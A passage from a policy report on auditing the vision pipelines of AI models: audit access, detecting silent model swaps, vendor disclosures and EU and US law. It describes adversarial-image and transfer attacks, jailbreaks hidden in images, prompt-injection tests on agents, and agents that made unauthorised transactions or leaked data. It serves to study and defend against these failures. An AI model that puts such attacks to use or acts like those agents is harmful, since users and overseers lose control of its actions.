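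Even a gradient search can miss the worst case, because it moves from a starting image in the most promising direction and may stop at one that is bad but not the worst. Still, attackers without the weights can only search less effectively, so a model that withstands the auditor's attempts will probably withstand theirs.

### Finding the part that failed

Most results obtained through an API have several possible causes. Inside access lets an auditor rule them out one by one.

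| Result through the API | Possible causes | Check with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| An altered image has no effect | The encoder resists it, a filter removes the perturbation, or resizing blurs it | Switch off the filter, then send the image at its final size |
| The service refuses an image | A separate classifier blocked it, or the model declined | Send the image to the model without the classifier |
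| The model reports text that the user can't see | Resizing exposed it, or the model misread a texture | Look at the resized image |
| The model misdescribes a plain scene | The encoder or the language model is at fault | Exchange the altered picture's vectors for clean ones |

The first row matters most for a vendor that claims its model is robust. The encoder itself may resist altered images, or a filter may recognise the traces of published attacks and block them. An auditor can't distinguish the two through an API, but the filter may fail as soon as someone publishes a different attack. With inside access, the auditor can turn the filter off and repeat the test. If the attack now works, the protection came from the filter, and the auditor can search for an image that gets past both the filter and the encoder.

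To tell whether an error comes from the encoder or the language model, the auditor records the encoder's vectors for the clean picture and for the altered one. The auditor then gives the language model the altered picture's vectors, but restores the clean vectors for a few patches at a time. If restoring one small group of patches brings back the right answer, the misleading content entered there. If the two sets of vectors barely differ and the answer still changes, the language model is too sensitive to small differences.

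This kind of diagnosis also helps vendors fix the model. A vendor that knows only which images the model fails on can train it on those images, but Casper and colleagues warn that this may leave the underlying problem in place or create new problems.

### Is black-box testing enough?

Besides access to gradients, Casper and colleagues want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. For a vision pipeline, this could include the name of the resampling filter and a list of attacks the vendor has already tried. They add that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can change the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the fault. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that stricter scrutiny requires more access.

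Google took nearly the opposite position in 2021 when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits more carefully. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any design and measure how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage matters a lot for vision, because a test through the API includes the real filters and resizing. An auditor who attacks the encoder alone may overstate the danger by finding a perturbation that the rest of the pipeline would destroy.

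Vendors also worry about theft. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that an evaluator can work out a model's size and some of its architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Activations and gradients reveal more, and may let someone recover parts of the model or even its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

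Black-box testing has found a great deal. Neither the calendar attack on Gemini CLI nor O-Attack required inside access. O-Attack succeeds so often that access to gradients would add little to the finding that the models are weak. Gradients become important once black-box attacks start to fail, because the auditor then has to decide whether the model has improved or the attacks are just outdated.

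### A model that changes after the test

A test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. A vendor may later update the model without notice, send some requests to a different model, or run the same model differently on another platform, as Google appears to have done with image tokens. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that providers have switched evaluators to weaker or quantised models during heavy demand without telling them. A quantised model stores its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run but can make it less accurate.

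Changes can also be accidental. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for customers to monitor models themselves.

The best-known method for doing so comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service under test, collects several answers from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same source. For any two answers to a prompt, the method counts the positions at which they have the same token. Apart from a scaling factor, it then calculates

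distance = (average match within set A) + (average match within set B) − 2 × (average match between A and B).

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the reference match at 20 of 50 positions, two from the service also match at 20, and an answer from the reference matches one from the service at 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets produce a distance at least as large.

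With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each test. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have.

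Nobody outside the vendor has reference weights for a closed model, but an auditor can compare the service's answers with its earlier ones or with another platform's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers with the official service and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on two sets of exam questions. A reseller that passes such a test could still be serving the wrong model, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

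### Cheaper alarms

Later methods are cheap enough to run continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one for services that return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The auditor sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply. The returned numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several of them. It can detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with 146 dollars for Model Equality Testing.

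The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine changes on 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. A change can mean a new model, new hardware or new software. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the probabilities it requires.

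B3IT, a method that Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2026, detects changes to a model using only the text of its replies. It searches for short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but with these prompts it sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

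B3IT checks five prompts three times each. If two tokens are equally likely on a prompt, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same one all three times. If the prompts are independent, this would happen on all five in about one in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). Over 23 days, B3IT detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public change log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

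A wider search found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. That search left out endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, so it is weak evidence about the vendors' most expensive models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

Partial routing is harder to detect than a complete switch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries an auditor needs as

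m = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where ε is the share of requests that go to another model, q is the chance that such a request gives itself away, and δ is the chance of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. If 10% of requests go elsewhere, 30% of those are recognisable and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a miss, the answer is about 100 queries. A subtler substitution with q = 0.1 takes about 300, and the true substitutions also become harder to separate from false alarms.

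Researchers disagree about how reliable such checks are. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider quantised the model or replaced it for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for a few cents in fees, while correctly clearing all 26 standard endpoints of honest providers. But it scores the answers on the auditor's own computer, which in practice requires a copy of the model. The test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also requires a copy, because it compares the service with an authentic model run locally.

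A dishonest provider may also recognise the auditor's queries and use the original model to answer only those. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) showed this for image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid recognisable query patterns for this reason.

### Would these methods detect a change in vision?

Model Equality Testing, log-probability tracking, B3IT and API-TAIL all use text prompts, which never pass through the vision pipeline, so an auditor who finds no change learns almost nothing about how the service handles images. The vendor could replace the resampling filter or change an input classifier for images without affecting any of these tests. A new vision encoder would also go undetected if the vendor left the language model unchanged.

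Two projects do use images, but for other purposes. *SIF* (2026) fingerprints vision-language models with special questions about images that let a model's owner recognise a copy. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, flagged only 4% of these questions as suspicious, compared with 86% for an older method. The fingerprints help establish whose model someone is running, which is a different problem from detecting that a vendor has changed its own model.

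Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the closest thing to a working check, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Kimi's Chinese developer released it so that customers could check whether other companies run its open model correctly. It includes two image benchmarks and gives the scores of the developer's own service for reference: 91.0 on OCRBench, which tests reading, and 78.8 on MMMU Pro Vision. A host that resized pictures badly would probably score lower, but small changes could escape notice because a score of 91% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could publish similar reference scores for each platform that sells their models, without revealing how those models work.

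An auditor could also adapt the text methods by sending the model a fixed set of pictures that it reads inconsistently, along with a few text-only prompts, every day. One picture might be a blurred digit that the model reads as 3 about half the time and as 8 otherwise. If the mix of answers about the pictures shifted while the text answers stayed the same, the change would probably be in the vision pipeline. Test patterns that reveal the resizing method would narrow it down further. The idea follows directly from B3IT, but someone would have to test how stable the mix of answers is on an unchanged service.

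### What the bill gives away

An auditor can also learn from the number of tokens billed. OpenAI bills an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels as 1,229 tokens, which is 32 × 32 patches multiplied by 1.2. If OpenAI had not published the patch size or the multiplier, an auditor could work out both by widening the image one pixel at a time and watching the token count. At 1,025 pixels, the image needs a 33rd column of patches, and the count rises by about 38 tokens. It stays there until the width passes 1,056 pixels. The 32-pixel interval between increases is the width of a patch. If patches are square, the new column has 32 of them, and dividing the increase by 32 gives a multiplier of about 1.2.

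The same approach can reveal a size limit, because the bill stops rising once the service starts to shrink the image. In OpenAI's example for GPT-5.6, a 6,000 × 6,000 image would need 35,344 patches at the "original" setting, which is over the limit, but only 2,500 after resizing at the "high" setting.

Developers already use bills to draw conclusions about the vision pipeline. In *Documentation /docs/guides/images-vision*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user attributes mismatches between bills and published formulas to hidden multipliers, undocumented resizing and a fixed overhead for each request. An auditor has to separate these effects before drawing conclusions about the pipeline.

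Billed token counts also reflect commercial decisions. According to *GPT-4o-mini Vision API*, another discussion on the forum, an 1,800 × 2,400 image came to 765 tokens before a multiplier of 33.33 for GPT-4o mini raised the total to about 25,500. OpenAI reportedly confirmed that the multiplier was intended to make an image cost the same on the cheaper model as on an early version of GPT-4o. The higher count therefore doesn't show that the smaller model processed images in 33 times as much detail.

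An auditor can therefore learn more from a bill about geometry than about perception. The bill can't identify the resampling filter or the encoder, and a vendor may change either without changing the token count. Checking the bill for one fixed picture every day is still worthwhile, because it costs almost nothing and an unexpected change shows that the vendor has changed something, though possibly only the price.

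### Access without handing over the weights

A vendor can give auditors more than ordinary API access in several ways without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues propose an API that lets auditors run white-box methods on the vendor's servers, where the weights stay. For vision, an auditor could submit a picture and a target description, and the server would return the gradient for every pixel. A more cautious vendor could run the whole search for an image that produces the target description, then return only the final image and the model's answer. This would reveal less about the model, but the auditor would have to trust the vendor to run the search properly.

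Even restricted access can leak the model. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parameters. They suggest letting the vendor object to a particular request and having a third party decide. They also describe how auditors could develop tests on a mock model, to which they have full access, and then submit those tests to run on the real one.

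Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the vendor's offices. Inspectors of nuclear facilities work on site, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and permissions limited to what each evaluator needs. These precautions take staff time, and the staff may have no experience with them.

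A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor in which a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. Running an audit inside one could hide the auditor's test images from the vendor and the model's weights from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

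### Proposals and practice in 2026

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels: black-box (minimal information), grey-box (substantial information), and white-box (comprehensive information). Grey-box access shows part of the model's internal workings, such as word probabilities or some activations. The levels are meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, a term the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses but does not define.

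Brundage and colleagues go further and propose audits of whole companies. Their January 2026 report describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with a rough cost and a forecast of when it would be feasible.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access to the system | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, word scores, safety classifiers on or off | Already in January 2026 |
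| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, all safeguards removable | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Even AAL-1 would help with vision, because an auditor who can switch classifiers off can tell whether a classifier blocked an image or the model itself resisted it. AAL-2 would also have auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

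Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. A certificate for a vision system would therefore have to name the model version, platform, resizing method and input filters. They also warn that auditors who rely on a company for income or future access may hesitate to report bad news about it, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying for audits.

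At the start of 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit organisations METR and Apollo Research had deeper access to some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, these four organisations still tested through an API, with extras such as the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, some internal documents and one staff interview.

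Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An evaluator with a few days can run existing tests but has little chance to design an attack for a particular vision pipeline.

These assessments focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by the model. Brundage and colleagues don't list resistance to altered images among the main subjects, so even the evaluators with the best access provide little public evidence about it. Vision tests would be relatively easy to add, because a vendor could show auditors the resized image and let them switch off the input filters without revealing any weights. Auditors could then run published transfer attacks against the model itself.

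## What do vendors disclose, and what must they?

Outside evaluators publish little about altered images, so a deployer has to rely mostly on what the vendor chooses or is legally required to report. System cards, the main voluntary document, have become long but devote little space to vision. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has more than 70 pages, and its section on vision is three sentences and a table.

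### From GPT-4V to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first system card on image input, for GPT-4V in September 2023, covered only that subject. Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers* reports that more than 1,000 people tried the model early, and that it eventually refused 97.2% of requests for illicit instructions and 100% of attempts to make it draw unfounded conclusions from an image.

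In the 2023 card, OpenAI also disclosed ordinary mistakes. The model sometimes missed characters, overlooked mathematical symbols and merged nearby pieces of text in an image. It gave both right and wrong answers to the same question about a medical scan. OpenAI had also found that users could get past the model's refusals by writing a forbidden question inside an image. As a countermeasure, it described extracting the text with OCR and checking it like any other message. The card did not describe the vision encoder or report any test with adversarial perturbations.

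A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) included a sentence saying that OpenAI had trained the model end to end on text, images and audio, and that a single neural network processed all of them. This ruled out a separate captioning program but left deployers unsure whether the network contained a vision encoder, because an encoder trained together with the language model can count as part of the same network.

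OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits even that sentence. Its section on data and training mentions diverse datasets and reinforcement learning but does not describe how the model takes in images. The tests in the vision section pair a picture with a request that OpenAI's rules forbid, then measure how often the response is safe. OpenAI reports general improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol and a decline in the hate category that was not statistically significant.

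These tests measure whether the model complies with harmful requests, so a model could score 100% on them and still misread an image, for example by describing a motorboat as three sheep. Neither the vision section nor the robustness section reports a test with adversarial perturbations, although researchers had by then been publishing such attacks on OpenAI's models for three years.

The largest addition to vendors' disclosures since 2023 is agent testing. OpenAI used an automated attacker to plant malicious instructions in third-party content, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted them 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%.

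An outside company, Gray Swan, tried 1,810 attacks from its own red-teaming competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 0.6% of the time against GPT-6 Astra (1 − 0.915^(1/15)). In practice, a few scenarios are probably much easier to attack than the rest.

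Deployers should read both results cautiously, for two reasons. Gray Swan's attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and OpenAI doesn't separate instructions in images from instructions in text, so a company whose product works from screenshots can't tell which rate applies to it. The attacks also came from competitions held no later than April 2026, at least four months before the model's release. In the tests of altered images, success rates against older attacks understated the danger, and the same could be true here.

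The card's figures on confirmation are more directly useful. OpenAI gave its models tasks in workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended results. Without a policy on when to ask the user first, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rate fell to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy did not reduce how often GPT-6 Astra leaked data (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it), so a deployer still needs to limit what the agent can access.

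### Comparing the vendors

OpenAI has kept the format for smaller releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on vision and prompt injection. Separate results for each version matter because a newer model can be worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists OpenAI's main findings on the models it released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, including a drop in jailbreak resistance that OpenAI responded to by adjusting what the models refuse.

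Anthropic discloses little about how its models process images. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises better vision but doesn't explain what improved it. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the architecture, parameter count, training data or training methods of Claude Fable 5, released earlier that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of the latest card, so the card presumably still omits the architecture. That card does have a section on prompt injection in agents, and it includes work by METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

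Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the architecture in one sentence, as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer (a network that uses only some of its parts for each token) with built-in support for text, vision and audio. It reports the safety of responses to images only as a change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can tell which model did better but not how often either one failed.

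By contrast, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, discloses the vision encoder in Kimi K2.5, an open model that it also sells as a service. The model's card names the encoder, MoonViT, and gives its size as 400 million parameters. The rest of the card consists of benchmark scores and instructions for use, with no safety tests on images. In the table, a dash means the answer is not established.

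| Card | Vision architecture | Harmful images | Prompt injection | Adversarial perturbations | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (September 2023) | Not described | Refusal rates | Forbidden requests written in images | No test | Be My Eyes and expert testers |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Not described | Scores by category | Rates for agents, images not separated | No test in the vision or robustness sections | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
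| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Apparently not described | – | Section on agents | – | METR, UK AI Security Institute |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | One sentence | Change from previous model | – | No test | – |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Encoder named, with size | No test | No test | No test | None |

The outside testers named for GPT-4V worked on image input, but as far as the cards' headings indicate, those named for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did not work on vision. OpenAI lists the UK institute under alignment and monitorability and Apollo Research under alignment. Listing them is therefore not evidence that anyone independent has examined how the model handles altered images.

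SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers biology testing, is a good example of how to report outside testers' access to a model. It gives the dates when SecureBio received the model (26 October) and delivered its final report (13 November), a span of 15 working days. It also describes the versions tested, including one with the biological classifiers switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and some with full production safeguards.

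That arrangement let SecureBio find a weakness in the model that the classifiers would have hidden in the ordinary service. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while every version with full safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request without the classifiers. An auditor of a vision model would also need access to versions with and without safeguards.

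OpenAI has also described the design of an image system when it wanted others to build on it. In November 2026, it published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with separate sections on architecture, training data composition and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is imperfect, because describing a narrow classifier reveals less about OpenAI's main product than describing Astra's vision would.

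### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers led by Stanford University, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about whether a company discloses something, such as the sources of its training data, the computing power it used or the results of its risk tests. The researchers ask companies to report on their flagship model, check the answers against the criteria and award one point for each indicator met. For companies that don't take part, the researchers gather public information themselves.

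| Edition | Average of all companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 51 | 47 | 49 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 46 | 41 | 35 |

The 2025 edition covered 13 companies. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The average has fallen since 2024 partly because the index used new, more demanding indicators and covered a different set of companies, so the fall overstates how much secrecy has grown. Rankings within one year are more reliable than comparisons between years. OpenAI went from above average in the first edition to below average in the latest.

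The indicators closest to the vision pipeline cover basic properties of the model. The first edition had one each for input types, components, size and architecture, and a company could have earned all four points without naming its resampling filter or testing a single altered image. The index also gives a vendor the same credit for publishing poor results as for publishing good ones. IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose almost everything the index covers, but IBM releases its models' weights and so has less to protect than Anthropic or OpenAI.

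### What European law requires

Of the laws discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act requires vendors to document a model's architecture. Under Article 53, the vendor of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation that regulators can request, and must give a shorter set of information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the information for companies.

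Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds an AI system on another company's model is a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses a finished AI system is a "deployer". A firm that builds a receipt reader on Claude or Gemini is entitled to the information in Annex XII, but a firm that buys the finished receipt reader is not and has to ask its supplier.

Annex XI covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, and the types and format of its inputs and outputs. It also covers the design specifications, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin and selection of the training data. Vendors of models with "systemic risk" must also describe their evaluations and results, any adversarial testing, and, where applicable, how the system's software components "build or feed into each other". The Act presumes that any model trained with more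 than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category.

A regulator could use that last item to ask which program in the vision pipeline resizes an image, which filter it applies, which classifier processes the image first and what the encoder finally receives. Annex XII has no equivalent item.

| Information | Regulator, on request | Company building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and format of input | Yes | Yes, with maximum size | No duty |
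| Architecture | Yes, in detail | Yes, less detail | No duty |
| Main design choices and reasons | Yes | Not listed | No duty |
| How software components fit together | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Not listed | No duty |
| Adversarial testing and results | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Not listed | Limited summary under the code of practice |
| Training data | Type, origin, selection and amount | Type, origin and selection | Summary |

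The table shows the minimum information required. Article 53 also requires that the information give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A company that uses a model to read receipts could reasonably argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without knowing how often altered receipts cause errors. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept that argument, since the Act doesn't mention altered images in this context.

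### The code of practice

Vendors can show that they meet these duties by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, but have to show that they comply in some other way.

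The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that marks each item as meant for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. For architecture, the form asks for a general description, gives a transformer as an example and recommends about 20 words. Such a description may reveal little, since "a transformer that accepts text and images" would describe nearly every model in this field, whether or not it has a separate vision encoder. For size, the form lets vendors give downstream providers a broad range instead of an exact count.

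The form has fields for the input types the model accepts and the maximum size of each. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish more than that in their developer documentation. Google doesn't publish the dimensions of images after resizing, and it wouldn't have to supply them on the form, because the maximum size of an upload is a different figure.

The code's more promising commitment is that signatories will give downstream providers additional information on request if the providers need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own legal duties. Signatories are supposed to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. A company that builds on Claude could use this to ask whether Anthropic's resampling filter takes every original pixel into account, or how the current version performed against a recent transfer attack. The company would do well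 to explain in its request how the answer affects its product.

The safety chapter requires more thorough testing, including adversarial testing and, in many cases, evaluation by independent experts. But it concentrates on risks such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. An image that makes a model approve a violent photograph falls outside these categories, though one that made many agents act against their users at once might fall within them. Signatories have to publish summaries of their risk reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

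### What has changed, and who enforces it

The duties in Article 53 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Vendors of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which may include access to the source code. A downstream provider can file a complaint if it believes a vendor has broken the rules.

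The Act will also require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or medical devices, to make them resistant to attack. Article 15 mentions "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The agreement did not change the minimum lists in Annexes XI and XII.

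When the high-risk rules apply, they should give some deployers a stronger claim to information than Annex XII does. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. A company selling software that interprets scans would need evidence that the software withstands altered images, and could ask for test results in the contract. Content moderation, receipt reading and coding assistants are generally not high-risk uses, so Article 25 would not help their makers.

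### Where trade secrets stop the deployer

The duty to inform downstream providers applies "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, but the minimum information required by Annex XII includes the architecture. The Act doesn't explain what a vendor must disclose if it considers the architecture a trade secret. The code's form avoids this conflict because it requires only a short description, which is too general to reveal a trade secret.

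A vendor can't refuse to give regulators a document merely because it contains secrets, but Article 78 requires regulators to keep what they learn confidential. The AI Office could therefore learn that a vendor's resampling filter exposes customers to image-scaling attacks and be unable to disclose which filter it is, though it could tell the vendor to fix the problem.

Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a trade secret must not be generally known or readily accessible, must have commercial value because it is secret, and must be protected by reasonable steps from its owner. A vision encoder's weights would easily qualify, but the resampling filter may not, because outsiders have identified such filters by sending test patterns. The directive also allows people to learn a secret by studying or testing a product, unless they are under a valid duty not to. A vendor may try to create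 that duty by banning reverse engineering in its terms of service, so a deployer should read them before testing.

The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, without a new law. It could add an item on image processing or on resistance to altered inputs. An item on how the vendor resizes images would take vendors little effort to answer and would give companies building on the model useful information.

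### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, supported languages and output types. The law doesn't require them to disclose what types of input the model accepts, so a vendor could comply without mentioning that its model reads images.

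Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Most harm from a misread image would fall far short of that threshold. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the nature of what they removed, justify the removal as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the full version for five years.

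A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data, including the types of data. The summary may show that a vendor trained its model on captioned photographs or screenshots, but not whether it used adversarial images.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office to oversee those developers. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, and like that law it focuses on severe harm and has no provisions specific to vision. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for the most advanced models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

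A deployer in the United States learns more about the vision pipeline from the vendor's developer documentation than from any legally required disclosure. A large customer may get more through its contract, but a small one usually has to accept standard terms. A small customer that sells in Europe can still use its rights there as a downstream provider.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Vendors can argue that disclosure would help attackers more than customers. The argument is strongest for a vendor that uses a public vision encoder without changes, because an attacker who knew which encoder it was could download it and compute adversarial images on it directly. In the *ADVEDM* tests, this worked better than transferring images computed on a different model.

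Some evidence also supports keeping defences secret. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a JPEG filter lost most of its effectiveness against an attacker who had prepared for it. An attacker who knows which filter a vendor uses, and at what setting, can prepare more precisely than one who has to guess.

The usual reply is that transfer attacks already work without the vendor's help. Using only encoders that anyone can download, O-Attack made four closed models describe the attacker's picture for an average of 81.4% of images. Perfect knowledge of the pipeline could have raised that average by at most 18.6 percentage points.

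This reply holds for attacks that replace one scene with another, but it is less convincing for harder goals. At half the perturbation budget, O-Attack's average success rate on six models was 47.7%, which leaves attackers much more room to improve. Images that jailbreak one model have transferred poorly to others, and knowing the encoder and how it connects to the language model might help attackers significantly here. A vendor therefore has better reasons to withhold its exact architecture than a reader would infer from the headline success rates.

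The arguments for and against disclosure are stronger for some details than for others. Attackers gain most from weights and gradients, and less from the details of a defence. The resampling filter and patch size also help, but an attacker can work them out by sending some test images. Attackers gain almost nothing from an attack success rate. It might show which vendor is the easiest target, but researchers already publish such comparisons, and anyone can make one by sending the same altered pictures to several services.

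Few customers who deploy these models could do anything with the vision encoder's weights, but all of them could use a table showing how often named attacks succeeded against the current version, at what perturbation budget, and with the input filters on and off. Vendors have a commercial reason to withhold such a table, whatever the effect on security, because the results might be poor.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives Gray Swan's prompt injection success rates for two models and the number of attempts, without publishing the 1,810 attacks themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could report transfer attack results in the same way.

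## How are visual weaknesses tested for and reported?

Vendors learn about weaknesses in image input mainly through red-teaming before a release and reports from researchers and customers afterwards. In red-teaming, the vendor's staff and invited outsiders attack the model. Those who report weaknesses after release sometimes receive a reward, called a bug bounty. Red-teaming of images began largely with worries about harmful answers, and bug bounties come from ordinary software security, so neither is suited to a slightly altered photograph that makes a model describe the wrong scene.

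### Three kinds of test

| Test | What the tester tries to achieve | Who usually runs it | Access needed | Routine before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | An answer that breaks the vendor's rules | Vendor staff, invited experts, automated attackers | The model, ideally also without its filters | Yes |
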